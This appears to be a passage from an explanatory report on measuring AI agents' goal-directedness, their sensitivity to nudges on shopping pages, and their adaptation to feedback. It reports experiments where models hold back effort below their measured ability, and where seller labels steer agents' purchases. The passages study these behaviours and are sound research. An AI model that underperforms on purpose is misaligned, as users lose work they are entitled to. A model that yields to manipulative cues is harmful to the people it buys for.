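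The models' goal-directedness scores differed from their task performance. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high on goal-directedness because they carried out plans about as well in the task as in the separate test. GPT-4o scored lower because it was nearly perfect at carrying out plans in the separate test but no better than the others in the full task. The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks. Their ranking was also similar, apart from the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues measured persistence by making a half-built tower collapse and checking whether the model rebuilt it.

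The experiments also included instructions meant to change Gemini 2.0 Flash's motivation. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measuring ability predicted.

The method assumes that the model understands how the parts of the task fit together, since otherwise a low score could reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always did, although in three tasks the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The method also assumes that models try harder on small tasks. If the agent in the illustration had been lazy in the measuring test too, the predicted height might have been 17.4 cm instead of 18.0 cm, and its score would have risen from 0.6 to 0.75 even though its towers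 were the same. A score near 1 is therefore weaker evidence that an agent tried its hardest than a low score is that it held back.

Calling this "slacking" may also be unfair. Companies often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early could be putting that aim ahead of the tower. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who always balance their current task against background goals such as saving energy. Their score measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

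### Later evidence on effort

No study seems to have directly repeated the block experiments on newer models, but several from late 2025 and 2026 bear on the results. In *RetailBench* (2026), agents ran a simulated shop and often ordered stock or changed prices without checking key information such as demand and inventory. GPT-5.5 checked every critical category of information before 97% of its actions, while Grok-4.3 never did. Incomplete checking didn't disappear with the models of 2025, but the best newer models may have largely overcome it.

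These failures may not be due to a lack of effort. *LifePlanner* (2026), which tests agents on planning with location data and social media posts, also describes agents that decide before they have the evidence they need. But longer searches alone did not solve the problem, because the agents lacked skill in writing queries, which were often too broad or aimed at the wrong thing. To find out whether the agents in the shop lacked effort or skill, a researcher would have to test the same agents on information-gathering separately, as Everitt and colleagues did with measuring.

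A closer parallel appears in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025), where models mostly wrote less reasoning for two questions asked together than for the same two asked separately. This looks like the drop in measurements, although some of the reduction could come from not repeating steps.

The evidence on motivating prompts is mixed. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) added short messages before various tasks given to five models. Most of these models were as old as the ones Everitt and colleagues tested. Calling the task meaningless or futile consistently lowered effort and performance. Encouragement, threats and promises of money helped only in some cases.

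Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a much more consistent benefit. They asked seven models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and had other models judge the results without knowing which instructions had produced them. Adding a plea for effort significantly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and the version with the plea won 77% of the comparisons that were not ties. If a plea is enough to improve the work, the models were not using their full ability without it. These results can't be turned into a score between 0 and 1, because nobody knows how good the models' best work would be.

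Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had each model choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from different countries. The choices were coherent enough that a single ranking for each model and type of outcome predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay won a competition. Sometimes this outcome was near the top of the model's ranking, and sometimes it was near the bottom. Essays and other work written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), so the incentive made no detectable difference. A model's consistent answers about what it prefers are therefore poor evidence that it will pursue those things.

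### An agent in a maze

Both measures use only the agent's outward behaviour. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also examined the model's internal workings. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can run, a text map of a grid with walls and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The agent could always see the whole map, so poor memory or bad exploration could not explain its mistakes.

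The agent's moves were all optimal in open grids, and about two-thirds were optimal in the most maze-like ones. Arghal and colleagues then mirrored, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start and the goal, which left the difficulty the same. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to any measure of performance. An agent that relied on a habit such as "go right first" would probably have done worse on some versions, so the result supports the view that the goal's position guided the agent's moves.

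Arghal and colleagues found that a useless key could distract the agent. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the agent collected it and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, so the distraction is hardly visible in the success rate. In another grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. This is a reason to propose more than one goal when measuring goal-directedness, because "reach the square" predicts nearly all the agent's moves and "get the key" predicts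 many of the rest.

They trained small separate networks, called *probes*, to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probes could reconstruct what was in each square of the grid with roughly 70 to 75% accuracy. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions.

These maps offer another way to separate ability from pursuit. An agent that walks into a dead end may still be pursuing the goal, but using a faulty map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

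That figure probably overstates the case. In a fairly open grid, two of the four possible moves often shorten the route, so many mistakes would look correct by chance even on an unrelated map. The share was 88% in the most open grids where the agent made any mistakes, but only 37% in the most maze-like ones, where chance agreement is less likely. The real map also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did (87% against 82.5%). When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations, the agent's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. The probes show that the information is present in the model, but there is little evidence yet that the agent uses it in the form the probes extract.

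### Objections to measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. To make one of their technical objections, they imagine the mouse in a grid without cheese, then in one where a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. Random wandering is then as good as any strategy, and they worry that, under the definition, every agent is goal-directed towards things it can't influence.

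The formula shows that it doesn't. Without cheese, both moves have a utility of −1, so the predicted probability of each is

exp(−β) / (exp(−β) + exp(−β)) = 1/2

whatever the value of β. The goal predicts exactly what a coin toss predicts, and the score is log(1/2) − log(1/2) = 0. The black hole gives both moves a utility of +1, and the result is the same. It would be zero even for a mouse that always went left.

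Rajcic and Søgaard accept in a footnote that the score for the missing cheese is zero, but reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true, but it is a weak objection to the measure, because a score of zero means that the observations provide no evidence of the goal. The mouse may still want cheese, and putting some in the grid would test this. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives no score in these cases, because actual, random and predicted performance are all equal and the result is 0/0.

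A more serious objection concerns how precisely to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to stop it feeling hungry. It may or may not still want the cheese if it has to wait until tomorrow. Adding a condition to a goal always produces a slightly different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which one an agent is pursuing.

Experiments can separate any two descriptions that predict different actions. If the mouse has only ever come across cheddar, "wants cheese" and "wants cheddar" get the same score. If a researcher then puts cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and the mouse goes to the cheddar every time, "wants cheddar" scores 0.69 and "wants cheese" scores 0, because someone who knew only that the mouse wanted cheese could only guess which side it would choose. Similarly, "spend no more than £40" and "spend as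 little as possible" make the same predictions about the school's agent until it has to choose between two adequate offers at £35 and £39.

But there will always be a finer description of the goal that nobody has tested, such as "wants cheddar on weekdays", and an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues shows that a finer description can score higher than the true goal. They built a grid with a cliff along one edge and enlarged the area that counted as the goal. The best policy went to the nearest part of that area. As the area grew, the score for the true goal fell, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because a narrower goal, just the nearest squares, explained the behaviour better. The highest-scoring goal was therefore not the one for which the policy was optimal. Researchers should report which goals they compared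 and treat the highest-scoring one as the best of those.

A researcher who has measured how strongly an agent pursues each part of a goal can't assume that it will pursue the whole goal equally well. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives the example of a rat that wants a big yellow cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the same big cheese and a small pink one in another. Blending the rat's behaviours in those two situations is different from planning a route to all three cheeses.

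In Rajcic and Søgaard's other hard case, two mice can each smell the cheese and see what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. MacDermott and colleagues' method requires a diagram of causes without loops, but here each mouse's decision depends on the other's, which creates a loop. Methods from game theory can handle such loops, but they need assumptions about what each mouse knows, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

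A researcher can avoid the loop by scripting one of the mice. The scripted mouse becomes part of the environment, like the scripted clerk in a test of the school's agent, so the usual calculation works for the other mouse. The score describes how the agent behaves with that partner and may not hold with a different one. When agents keep adapting to each other, as forty purchasing agents might when glue runs short, no comparable shortcut exists. I think this is the strongest of the objections.

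It is not clear that examining a model's internals can establish its goal. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier to recognise models whose training had rewarded only a few steps, reasoning that such training encourages looking ahead. The classifier could distinguish these models from others on a second set of mathematics problems, but detecting how a model was trained is not the same as detecting a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier given their raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. They conclude that networks can implement the same goal in too many different ways for a probe to find it. The experiment doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because raw weights are particularly hard to interpret, and Arghal and colleagues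 did recover useful information from activations.

Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching agents in realistic simulations and recording features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without trying to define the agents' goals. This would be useful, but someone would still have to decide what counts as persistence and what the agent is persisting at. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept the existing measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) probably gives the best reply to the charge that these measures are subjective. The measures make the observer's interpretation explicit by scoring behaviour against stated candidate goals. They show that the behaviour fits some goal, but not that the goal is the agent's own. As with measurements made in the same reference frame, two researchers who start from the same candidate goals and variables should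 get the same number.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. The AI wants patients to get better and has correctly learned how well each treatment works. The observer has seen all the same results.

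The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that 40 out of every 100 of the original patients had naturally. Treatment B worked for all 40 of those patients, and treatment A worked for 20 of them. Nobody has seen how the other 60 would respond at that level. B might therefore work for 40 to 100 patients out of every 100, and A for 20 to 80. The AI could believe that B would help 80 and A only 20, or that A would help 80 and B only 40. Both beliefs fit everything the AI has ever done, but the first would lead it to choose B and the second to choose A.

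The observer can predict the AI's choices when the new situation is similar enough to the old one. If 90 of the original patients had that blood pressure, and B had worked for 80 of them and A for 20, the ranges would be 80 to 90 for B and 20 to 30 for A, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition for ruling out a choice this way, and prove that observing the agent in several environments can narrow the ranges. If the AI learns that something has changed and the observer has no idea how, the observer can't use past behaviour to rule out any choice.

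The observer is even worse off if the AI pursues something slightly different from what its designers measure. For example, it might have its own notion of health that usually agrees with the medical test. If nobody knows how closely the two are related, the observer can't use the AI's past behaviour to predict its choices in the new situation. If the observer knows that the AI's notion agrees with at least 90% of the test's good results, they can still set limits on what the AI might prefer, but the limits are wider than before.

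These proofs assume a competent agent that consistently does what it thinks best. Bellot and colleagues extend them to agents that are only approximately right about the world or only approximately choose the best action. In both cases, the bounds on the agent's predicted behaviour are looser, so the predictions are less precise. Language-model agents, which get distracted by useless keys, are presumably harder to predict than the medical AI.

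Where possible, researchers can solve this problem by testing the agent under the change they are interested in. Suppose the school's suppliers plan to start charging for returns. Fifty past orders might show beyond doubt that the agent tries to keep the total under £40, but they can't show whether it expects the school to return anything. A researcher could find out by adding the charge to copies of the suppliers' websites and running the orders again.

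## Measuring sensitivity to context

A researcher who adds a return charge to a supplier's website, changes nothing else and runs the orders again is measuring the agent's *sensitivity to context*. This is the change in an agent's choices when one feature of its surroundings changes and the rest stays fixed. In the notation for policies,

sensitivity = π(a | h′) − π(a | h)

where h and h′ are histories that differ only in that feature. Suppose the school's agent buys from Supplier B in 50% of runs, and in 70% of runs once B's page includes the words "best seller". Its sensitivity to those words is 20 percentage points.

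### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

An agent with no sensitivity to context would buy the same glue whatever the manager asked for. She wants the agent to respond when she cuts the budget from £40 to £35, but not to prefer a product because it is in the left-hand column. The "best seller" label is harder to classify. If it is true, it is weak evidence of quality, but the seller wrote it to win the sale and the agent can't check it.

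The person the agent acts for has the best claim to decide whether a label is relevant. It is relevant if a manager asks for "whatever most schools buy", but not if the manager asks for the lowest price. Most requests don't mention labels, so the developer in effect decides through training and standing instructions. Researchers should therefore write down before the test which responses they count as unwanted, and on whose behalf. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, suggest that adapting to a user's needs or to credible evidence can be appropriate, while yielding to social pressure or manipulative framing is not. They leave open how to distinguish the two in a particular deployment.

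Acting on a preference can be wrong even when the user holds it. The manager may want the cheapest glue, for instance, except when a pupil is allergic to it. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use remembered preferences, contains preferences that are true and relevant to a request but unsuitable in the situation. A classifier that was not given the situation recommended using the preference in 99.4% of cases.

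*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of sensitivity in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The newest models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, almost never failed when the user named a budget, colour or brand. But position also affected their choices: GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle ones. Telling agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce the effect. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

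Agents can also respond too little to differences that users care about. When one product was rated 0.1 higher on a five-star scale than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 chose one of the others about 15% of the time.

### How ABxLab works

A *nudge* is a change in how options are presented that shifts choices without removing any option or greatly changing incentives. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABxLab, a program for studying nudges on realistic websites. When an agent requests a page, ABxLab edits the page's code before passing it on. It can add "This product is a best seller!" under a product's title or change a price, and the edit appears to the agent as part of the shop's own page. Researchers therefore don't need to build their own shop.

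In the main experiment, each agent started with two product pages open in separate tabs of a simulated shop, and its task was to add the best product to the cart. It saw the pages as text, without pictures. The run ended when the agent put something in the cart or had taken ten actions.

The two products in each pair came from the same category. Their customer ratings, on a scale of 0 to 100%, differed by at most 10 points, and their prices by at most 50%. Cherep and colleagues left out products whose titles already contained phrases such as "top-rated". They wrote ten nudges, two of each type: authority ("Wirecutter's top pick", after a well-known review site), popularity, scarcity, discouragement ("Final sale") and incentives. They tested each nudge on 50 product pairs in three conditions, with the nudge on neither product, on the first or on the second, which took 10 × 50 × 3 = 1,500 runs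 for each model.

They then repeated the experiment with new pairs that had identical ratings, and again with those pairs after ABxLab had made the prices identical too. Each of the 17 models completed 1,500 runs in each of the three versions, for a total of 76,500 runs, and further experiments took the total above 80,000.

Some of the ten texts change what the buyer gets, so they are not nudges in the strict sense. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", for example, halves the price of each item. When ratings and prices were matched, this offer had an effect of 58 points for goods that people use up, such as chocolate, and 49 points for durable goods, such as mirrors. Few people need a second mirror, so the agents were probably responding partly to the wording.

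### Agents compared with people

Thirty people also made the choices in the original experiment. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with brackets around those that are not statistically significant. Each effect is roughly the gap between how often the agent chose the product with the feature and how often it chose the other one. An effect of 20 means a split of about 60 to 40, and an effect of 100 would mean the agent always chose the product with the feature. A negative effect means the agent favoured the other product.

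| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Nudged | Nudged, with ratings and prices matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | (4.0) | (5.0) | (9.4) | 9.9 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −35.4 | (7.8) | (9.0) | (0.7) | (−5.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (−9.2) | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | (2.2) | 61.0 | 24.2 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | (−13.6) | 43.1 | 21.2 | 30.5 | 35.4 |
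| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (−2.0) | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | (7.7) | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | (−2.0) | 65.6 | (6.4) | 23.9 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | (2.9) | (−0.9) | (0.5) | (0.0) |
| GPT-4o | (−10.0) | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | (−21.1) | 20.6 | 34.3 | (−4.0) | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | (6.1) | 73.8 | 16.2 | 8.8 | 25.2 |
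| GPT-5 Nano | (−0.3) | 36.6 | 28.2 | (3.7) | 11.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | (5.2) | 64.7 | 30.2 | (1.4) | 9.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 23.1 | 50.6 | 16.5 | 8.1 | (8.7) |
| o3 | (13.4) | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| o4 Mini | (11.1) | 81.2 | (12.4) | 8.5 | 38.5 |

All these models are now old, so the patterns matter more than the exact numbers. The clearest difference is in ratings, which affected 16 of the 17 models more than they affected people. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension they measured. Each model's average effect across the four features was larger, at about 13 to 31 points compared with 7 for people. But the conclusion doesn't hold for nudges alone, since only eight of the 17 models in the original experiment responded to them more strongly than people did.

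A small effect doesn't always mean that an agent chose well. GPT-4.1 Nano hardly responded to nudges, but only because about 94% of the time it bought whichever product it had viewed first.

When products had equal ratings, o3's preference for the cheaper one rose from 15.2 to 83.3 points and Llama 4 Maverick's from 30.2 to 93.2. When prices were also equal, nudges had a much larger effect on most models, and many agents strongly preferred the product they had viewed second. Most agents seem to have compared ratings first, then prices, and then used labels or order to break any remaining tie. The size of a difference mattered surprisingly little. Once one product was clearly cheaper, a further price cut barely made agents more likely to choose it.

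Nudges seem to have little effect on o3 in one experiment (7.7 points) and a large effect in another (48.4 points), depending on what else differed between the products.

### When users state a preference

In these experiments the user had not said what mattered to them. Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget" or "The user doesn't trust recommendations from experts."

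The sentence about distrusting experts almost eliminated the effect of nudges, and sometimes reversed it. When told that the user valued expert recommendations highly, agents nearly always bought the nudged product and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. Sentences about price and ratings had similar effects.

This is encouraging because it means a user can remove an unwanted influence with one sentence. But the agents treated preferences as all-or-nothing instead of weighing them against other considerations. Someone on a tight budget might still pay 50 pence more for much better headphones, and an agent that looks only at the price would never choose them. A researcher should therefore test whether an agent responds to a preference by the right amount, as well as whether it responds at all.

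### Is the human comparison fair?

The people saw the same 50 pairs as the agents and made 1,500 choices, which makes the comparison better than one with figures from unrelated studies. But with only 30 participants, the effects of order, rating and price were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the results don't show that people ignore ratings. The participants also used a simple interface built for the experiment, while the agents had to operate the shop.

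Differences in taste could also make the average effects smaller for humans. If some people choose headphones by brand and others by battery life, the average effect of ratings will be small even if everyone follows a firm rule. An agent run 1,500 times applies much the same rule every time, so averaging shrinks its effects less.

The forced choice may matter most, because an agent could not ask what the user needed, look for a third product or buy nothing. Choosing the higher-rated product is reasonable when the task is to buy "the best" and the agent knows little else. Someone who did this every time would have an effect of 100 points, yet few people would call that choice a bias. When two products have the same price and rating, a "best seller" label is also a sensible tie-breaker if it is true.

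This defence has limits. Cherep and colleagues cite research showing that customer ratings often correlate poorly with objective quality, and one rating in their published example came from only two reviews. In a smaller experiment with three products, having the highest rating still had an effect of 74 to 98 points across six models. The comparison supports the view that agents follow visible cues more uniformly than people do, which makes them easier for sellers to exploit, but it doesn't show that agents make worse choices.

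An earlier experiment scored the choices, so it could measure whether they were worse. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) adapted a game in which players choose between baskets of prizes and spend points to see what is inside. When the game offered one basket as the default, people chose it 88% of the time and the models, all now very old, chose it 89 to 100% of the time. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people chose it 37% of the time and the models 62 to 99%.

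The default was the basket with the most prizes, so accepting it was usually a good choice, and the models earned about as much as people. With random suggestions, every model earned significantly less than people (137 to 159 points, compared with 172). Some models also did worse than people without suggestions, but GPT-4o matched people in that case. Asking the models to reason step by step, or showing them games played by people, did not remove their sensitivity.

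### Does more reasoning help?

Newer models can reason at length before they act, and developers can usually set how much they reason. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reasoning makes agents harder to influence. The study adapted an experiment on human shoppers, using a simulated online grocery with two products in each of six categories, such as milk, bread and pasta. Each agent had to choose its preferred product in every category for a meal with the user's friends.

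The experiment had 3,600 agents, 600 for each of six models, and they made 21,600 choices. Half had reasoning switched off and half had it set to high. A third of the agents saw no nudge. Another third found one product in each category already selected, which is a *default nudge*. The rest saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction in its category, which is a *social-influence nudge*. The nudges favoured one set of products for half the agents and another set for the other half, so agents that ignored the nudge would choose the nudged product about 50% of the time.

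| Nudge | Chose nudged product, no reasoning | Chose nudged product, high reasoning | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | About 50% | 0.95 (0.81 to 1.12) |
| Default | 92% | 86% | 0.51 (0.41 to 0.62) |
| Social influence | 96% | 98% | 1.71 (1.26 to 2.20) |

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Reasoning lowered the chance that an agent kept the default from 92% to 86%, which roughly halved the odds, from 11.5 to 6.1. It raised the odds of following the social label by 71%, but the probability rose by only about two percentage points. When a probability is near 100%, a small change in it can change the odds a great deal. Both nudges had very strong effects at either reasoning setting.

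Halimeh and colleagues explain the opposite results with dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. A default works when the agent does nothing, but reasoning leads the agent to compare the two products, and it may then find a reason to switch. A satisfaction label works only if the agent takes it into account, and reasoning gives it more opportunity to do so. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

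The averages also hide large differences between models:

| Model | Kept the default: no reasoning → high | Followed the social label: no reasoning → high |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (larger) | 84% → 73% | 99.7% → 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (smaller) | 89% → 88% | 91% → 99% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (larger) | 84% → 48% | No clear change |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (smaller) | 93% → 88% | No clear change |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (larger) | 92% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
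| Claude Haiku 4.5 (smaller) | 100% → 99% | 97% → nearly 100% |

Reasoning weakened the default mainly in the larger models, with an odds ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.77 in the smaller ones. In Gemini 3.5 Flash it removed the effect, leaving a rate of 48%, which is about chance. Reasoning strengthened the effect of the social label only in the smaller models, where the odds ratio was 2.09. The larger models already followed the label almost every time without reasoning, so the effect could hardly increase. Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted these differences and treat them as tentative, which seems right because they tested only three models of each size and Claude Sonnet 4.6 barely changed.

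It is also debatable whether following the satisfaction label was a mistake. An agent choosing milk for someone's friends has reason to prefer the one customers like best. Reasoning may have made the agents slightly better at using evidence if the label is honest, but slightly easier to deceive if a seller invented it.

Another experiment suggests that reasoning changes how models respond to evidence and pressure in different ways. Blandfort and colleagues gave five families of models hypothetical choices about people, including which of two groups to save from death, and added a cue favouring one side. With reasoning switched on, appeals such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group had 65% less effect on average in the life-saving task, but about the same effect as before in a test of social stereotypes. Worked examples that consistently favoured one group became more than three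 times as influential in both. In their written reasoning, the models often treated the examples as clues to a hidden rule of the task. The experiment tested answers to isolated questions, not the behaviour of agents, but the results fit the idea that reasoning increases the influence of whatever looks like evidence. If this holds for agents, a seller could sway them by making a sales pitch look like data.

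### Reporting the result

A report on sensitivity should give the effect in percentage points and the two rates behind it. "The label raised the share from 96% to 98%" is easier to judge than "the label raised the odds by 71%", and also shows when a rate is close to its maximum.

Choice rates near 100% don't distinguish strong influences from weak ones. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, solved this by raising the price of the labelled product until the agent chose it only half the time. They call the extra cost the label's *price-equivalent*. At equal prices, GPT-4o, their main test model, always chose a product labelled "chosen by over 10,000 customers", and it took a 12.9% premium to reduce that rate to half. It chose products marked "Only a few left in stock" 95% of the time at equal prices, but a 1.6% premium was enough to reduce that rate to half. On a £34.50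 order of glue, the two labels would be worth about £4.45 and 55 pence.

Price-equivalents are harder to compare between models because they also depend on how sensitive each model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro kept choosing some labelled products at more than double the price, mostly because price had so little effect on its choices.

Here too, the number of different products matters as well as the number of runs. Buecheler and colleagues ran 1,152 trials for each label, but used only six pairs of products. The price-equivalent of the "10,000 customers" label ranged from 10% to more than 26% across those pairs, and rewording the task changed the results for strong labels by up to about eight points. When Blandfort and colleagues reran their tests unchanged, choice rates moved by 1 to 3 points on average, compared with 12 to 18 points when they added a cue.

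Researchers should also say which contexts they tried. Blandfort and colleagues recommend trying to push a model's choices in both directions, because in the life-saving task 18% of the significant effects went the opposite way from the one intended. The comparison condition matters too, because even minimal, uninformative context changed the answers of every model tested in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026). In the price experiments, GPT-4o almost always preferred a product with an extra neutral sentence to one without it. ABxLab's control pages had no extra sentence, so some of its nudge effects may come simply from having more text. This probably isn't the main explanation, since the customer-number label kept most of its price-equivalent (10.6%) when the other product had a neutral sentence of the same length.

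For the school's agent, a useful report might include the finding that a "best seller" label raised Supplier B's share of orders from 50% to 71%, an increase of 21 percentage points (95% interval 14 to 28). It would also give the number of different orders in each condition (400), the effect for each product (12 points for paint, 21 for paper and 30 for glue), and the model version and reasoning setting. It would explain that Supplier B appeared first in half the orders and that the control page had a neutral sentence in place of the label. It should also include how often the agent kept to the budget when the manager cut it from £40 to £35. Without this budget test, an agent that always bought from the first supplier on the page would appear to resist the label perfectly.

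## Measuring adaptation to feedback and drift over time

Suppose the glue from Supplier B arrives two days late, and the office manager tells the agent. *Adaptation* is a change in an agent's behaviour that results from feedback on its earlier actions. If the agent buys from Supplier A next time, her complaint may be the reason, but so may a change in prices. A researcher can separate the two by copying the agent after the first order, randomly telling some copies that the glue came late and others that it came on time, and giving every copy the same second order. In the notation for policies,

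effect of feedback = π(a | h, late) − π(a | h, on time)

where h is everything else the agent has observed. If 20% of the copies choose Supplier B after hearing that the glue was late, and 60% after hearing that it was on time, the effect is −40 percentage points.

### How long feedback lasts

Feedback can change behaviour on three timescales. Within a conversation, a user's complaint stays in the text that the model reads at every step. Across sessions, the complaint lasts only if the agent or its scaffold saves it, for example in a notes file. Across versions, developers may train the model on complaints from thousands of users, which changes the model itself.

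To test whether the manager's complaint has a lasting effect, a researcher can place the second order in the same session, in a new session with the notes, and in a new session without them. If the agent avoids Supplier B in a new session only when it has the notes, the change is stored in the notes. If a new version of the model avoids late suppliers even with an empty notes file, the change probably came from training.

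### Staying, switching and reversing

Psychologists often measure how frequently a subject repeats a choice that was rewarded and how frequently it abandons one that wasn't. They call the strategy of always doing both *win-stay, lose-shift*. It works perfectly when one option always gives a reward, the other never does, and the two occasionally swap, because a single failure then proves that they have swapped. In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), people doing a task of this kind switched after 96% of failures, and macaques after 71%.

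In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek a game with two planets, where each visit might produce gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 visits under each set of conditions. When one planet produced gold 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the settings allowed little randomness in word choice, the models switched planets after only 1 to 10% of the visits that produced no gold.

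This apparent stubbornness was close to the best strategy. A player who always visits the better planet finds gold 75 times on average, and Gemini-2.5 found it 74 times. A player who strictly followed win-stay, lose-shift would find it only 62.5 times, because they would keep leaving the better planet after bad luck and spend a quarter of the game on the worse one. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time, the models still made at least 80% of their visits to a single planet in 90 to 97% of games, but no strategy could have found more gold on average.

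Wang and colleagues also estimated how fast the models learned, using a standard formula:

new value = old value + A × (result − old value)

The result is 1 for gold and 0 for nothing, and A is the *learning rate*. For the unequal planets, the estimates of A ranged from 0.17 to 0.33. If A is 0.2, a planet valued at 0.75 falls to 0.60 after one empty visit and drops below a rival valued at 0.25 after five in a row. These estimates are uncertain because a second number in the same calculation, which describes how strictly a model picks the higher-valued planet, kept reaching the upper limit the researchers set.

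Slow learning does little harm when the better option never changes, so a *reversal test* changes it. The researcher lets the subject learn which of two options is better, swaps them without warning, and counts the choices the subject makes before switching. For the school's agent, Supplier A might deliver on time for ten orders and late from then on, while Supplier B does the opposite. The researcher should start counting after Supplier A's first late delivery, since the agent could not have known about the change before that.

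Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a similar test on agents that scheduled meetings over 90 turns. The agents had three groups of tools that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. After turns 40 and 65, Ye split each run into copies. In one copy a previously reliable group started working again, in another a different group took over, and in a control copy nothing changed.

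GPT-5.5 made 52% of its calls to tools that worked, both after a return to the earlier group of tools and in the control copies, where nothing had changed. Without the controls, this low share would have looked like poor adaptation. GPT-5.5 tended to call several groups in the same turn, which wasted calls but let it complete nearly every task. When a group that had never worked before became the working one, the share fell to 25%, but GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of turns, compared with 39% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

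Ye measured shares of calls, which don't show how many turns an agent takes to switch tools. An agent that used the broken tools for 12 turns and working ones for the next 13 would also score 52%. To measure speed, researchers should report the number of turns before the first successful call and the number before the agent stops using the broken tools.

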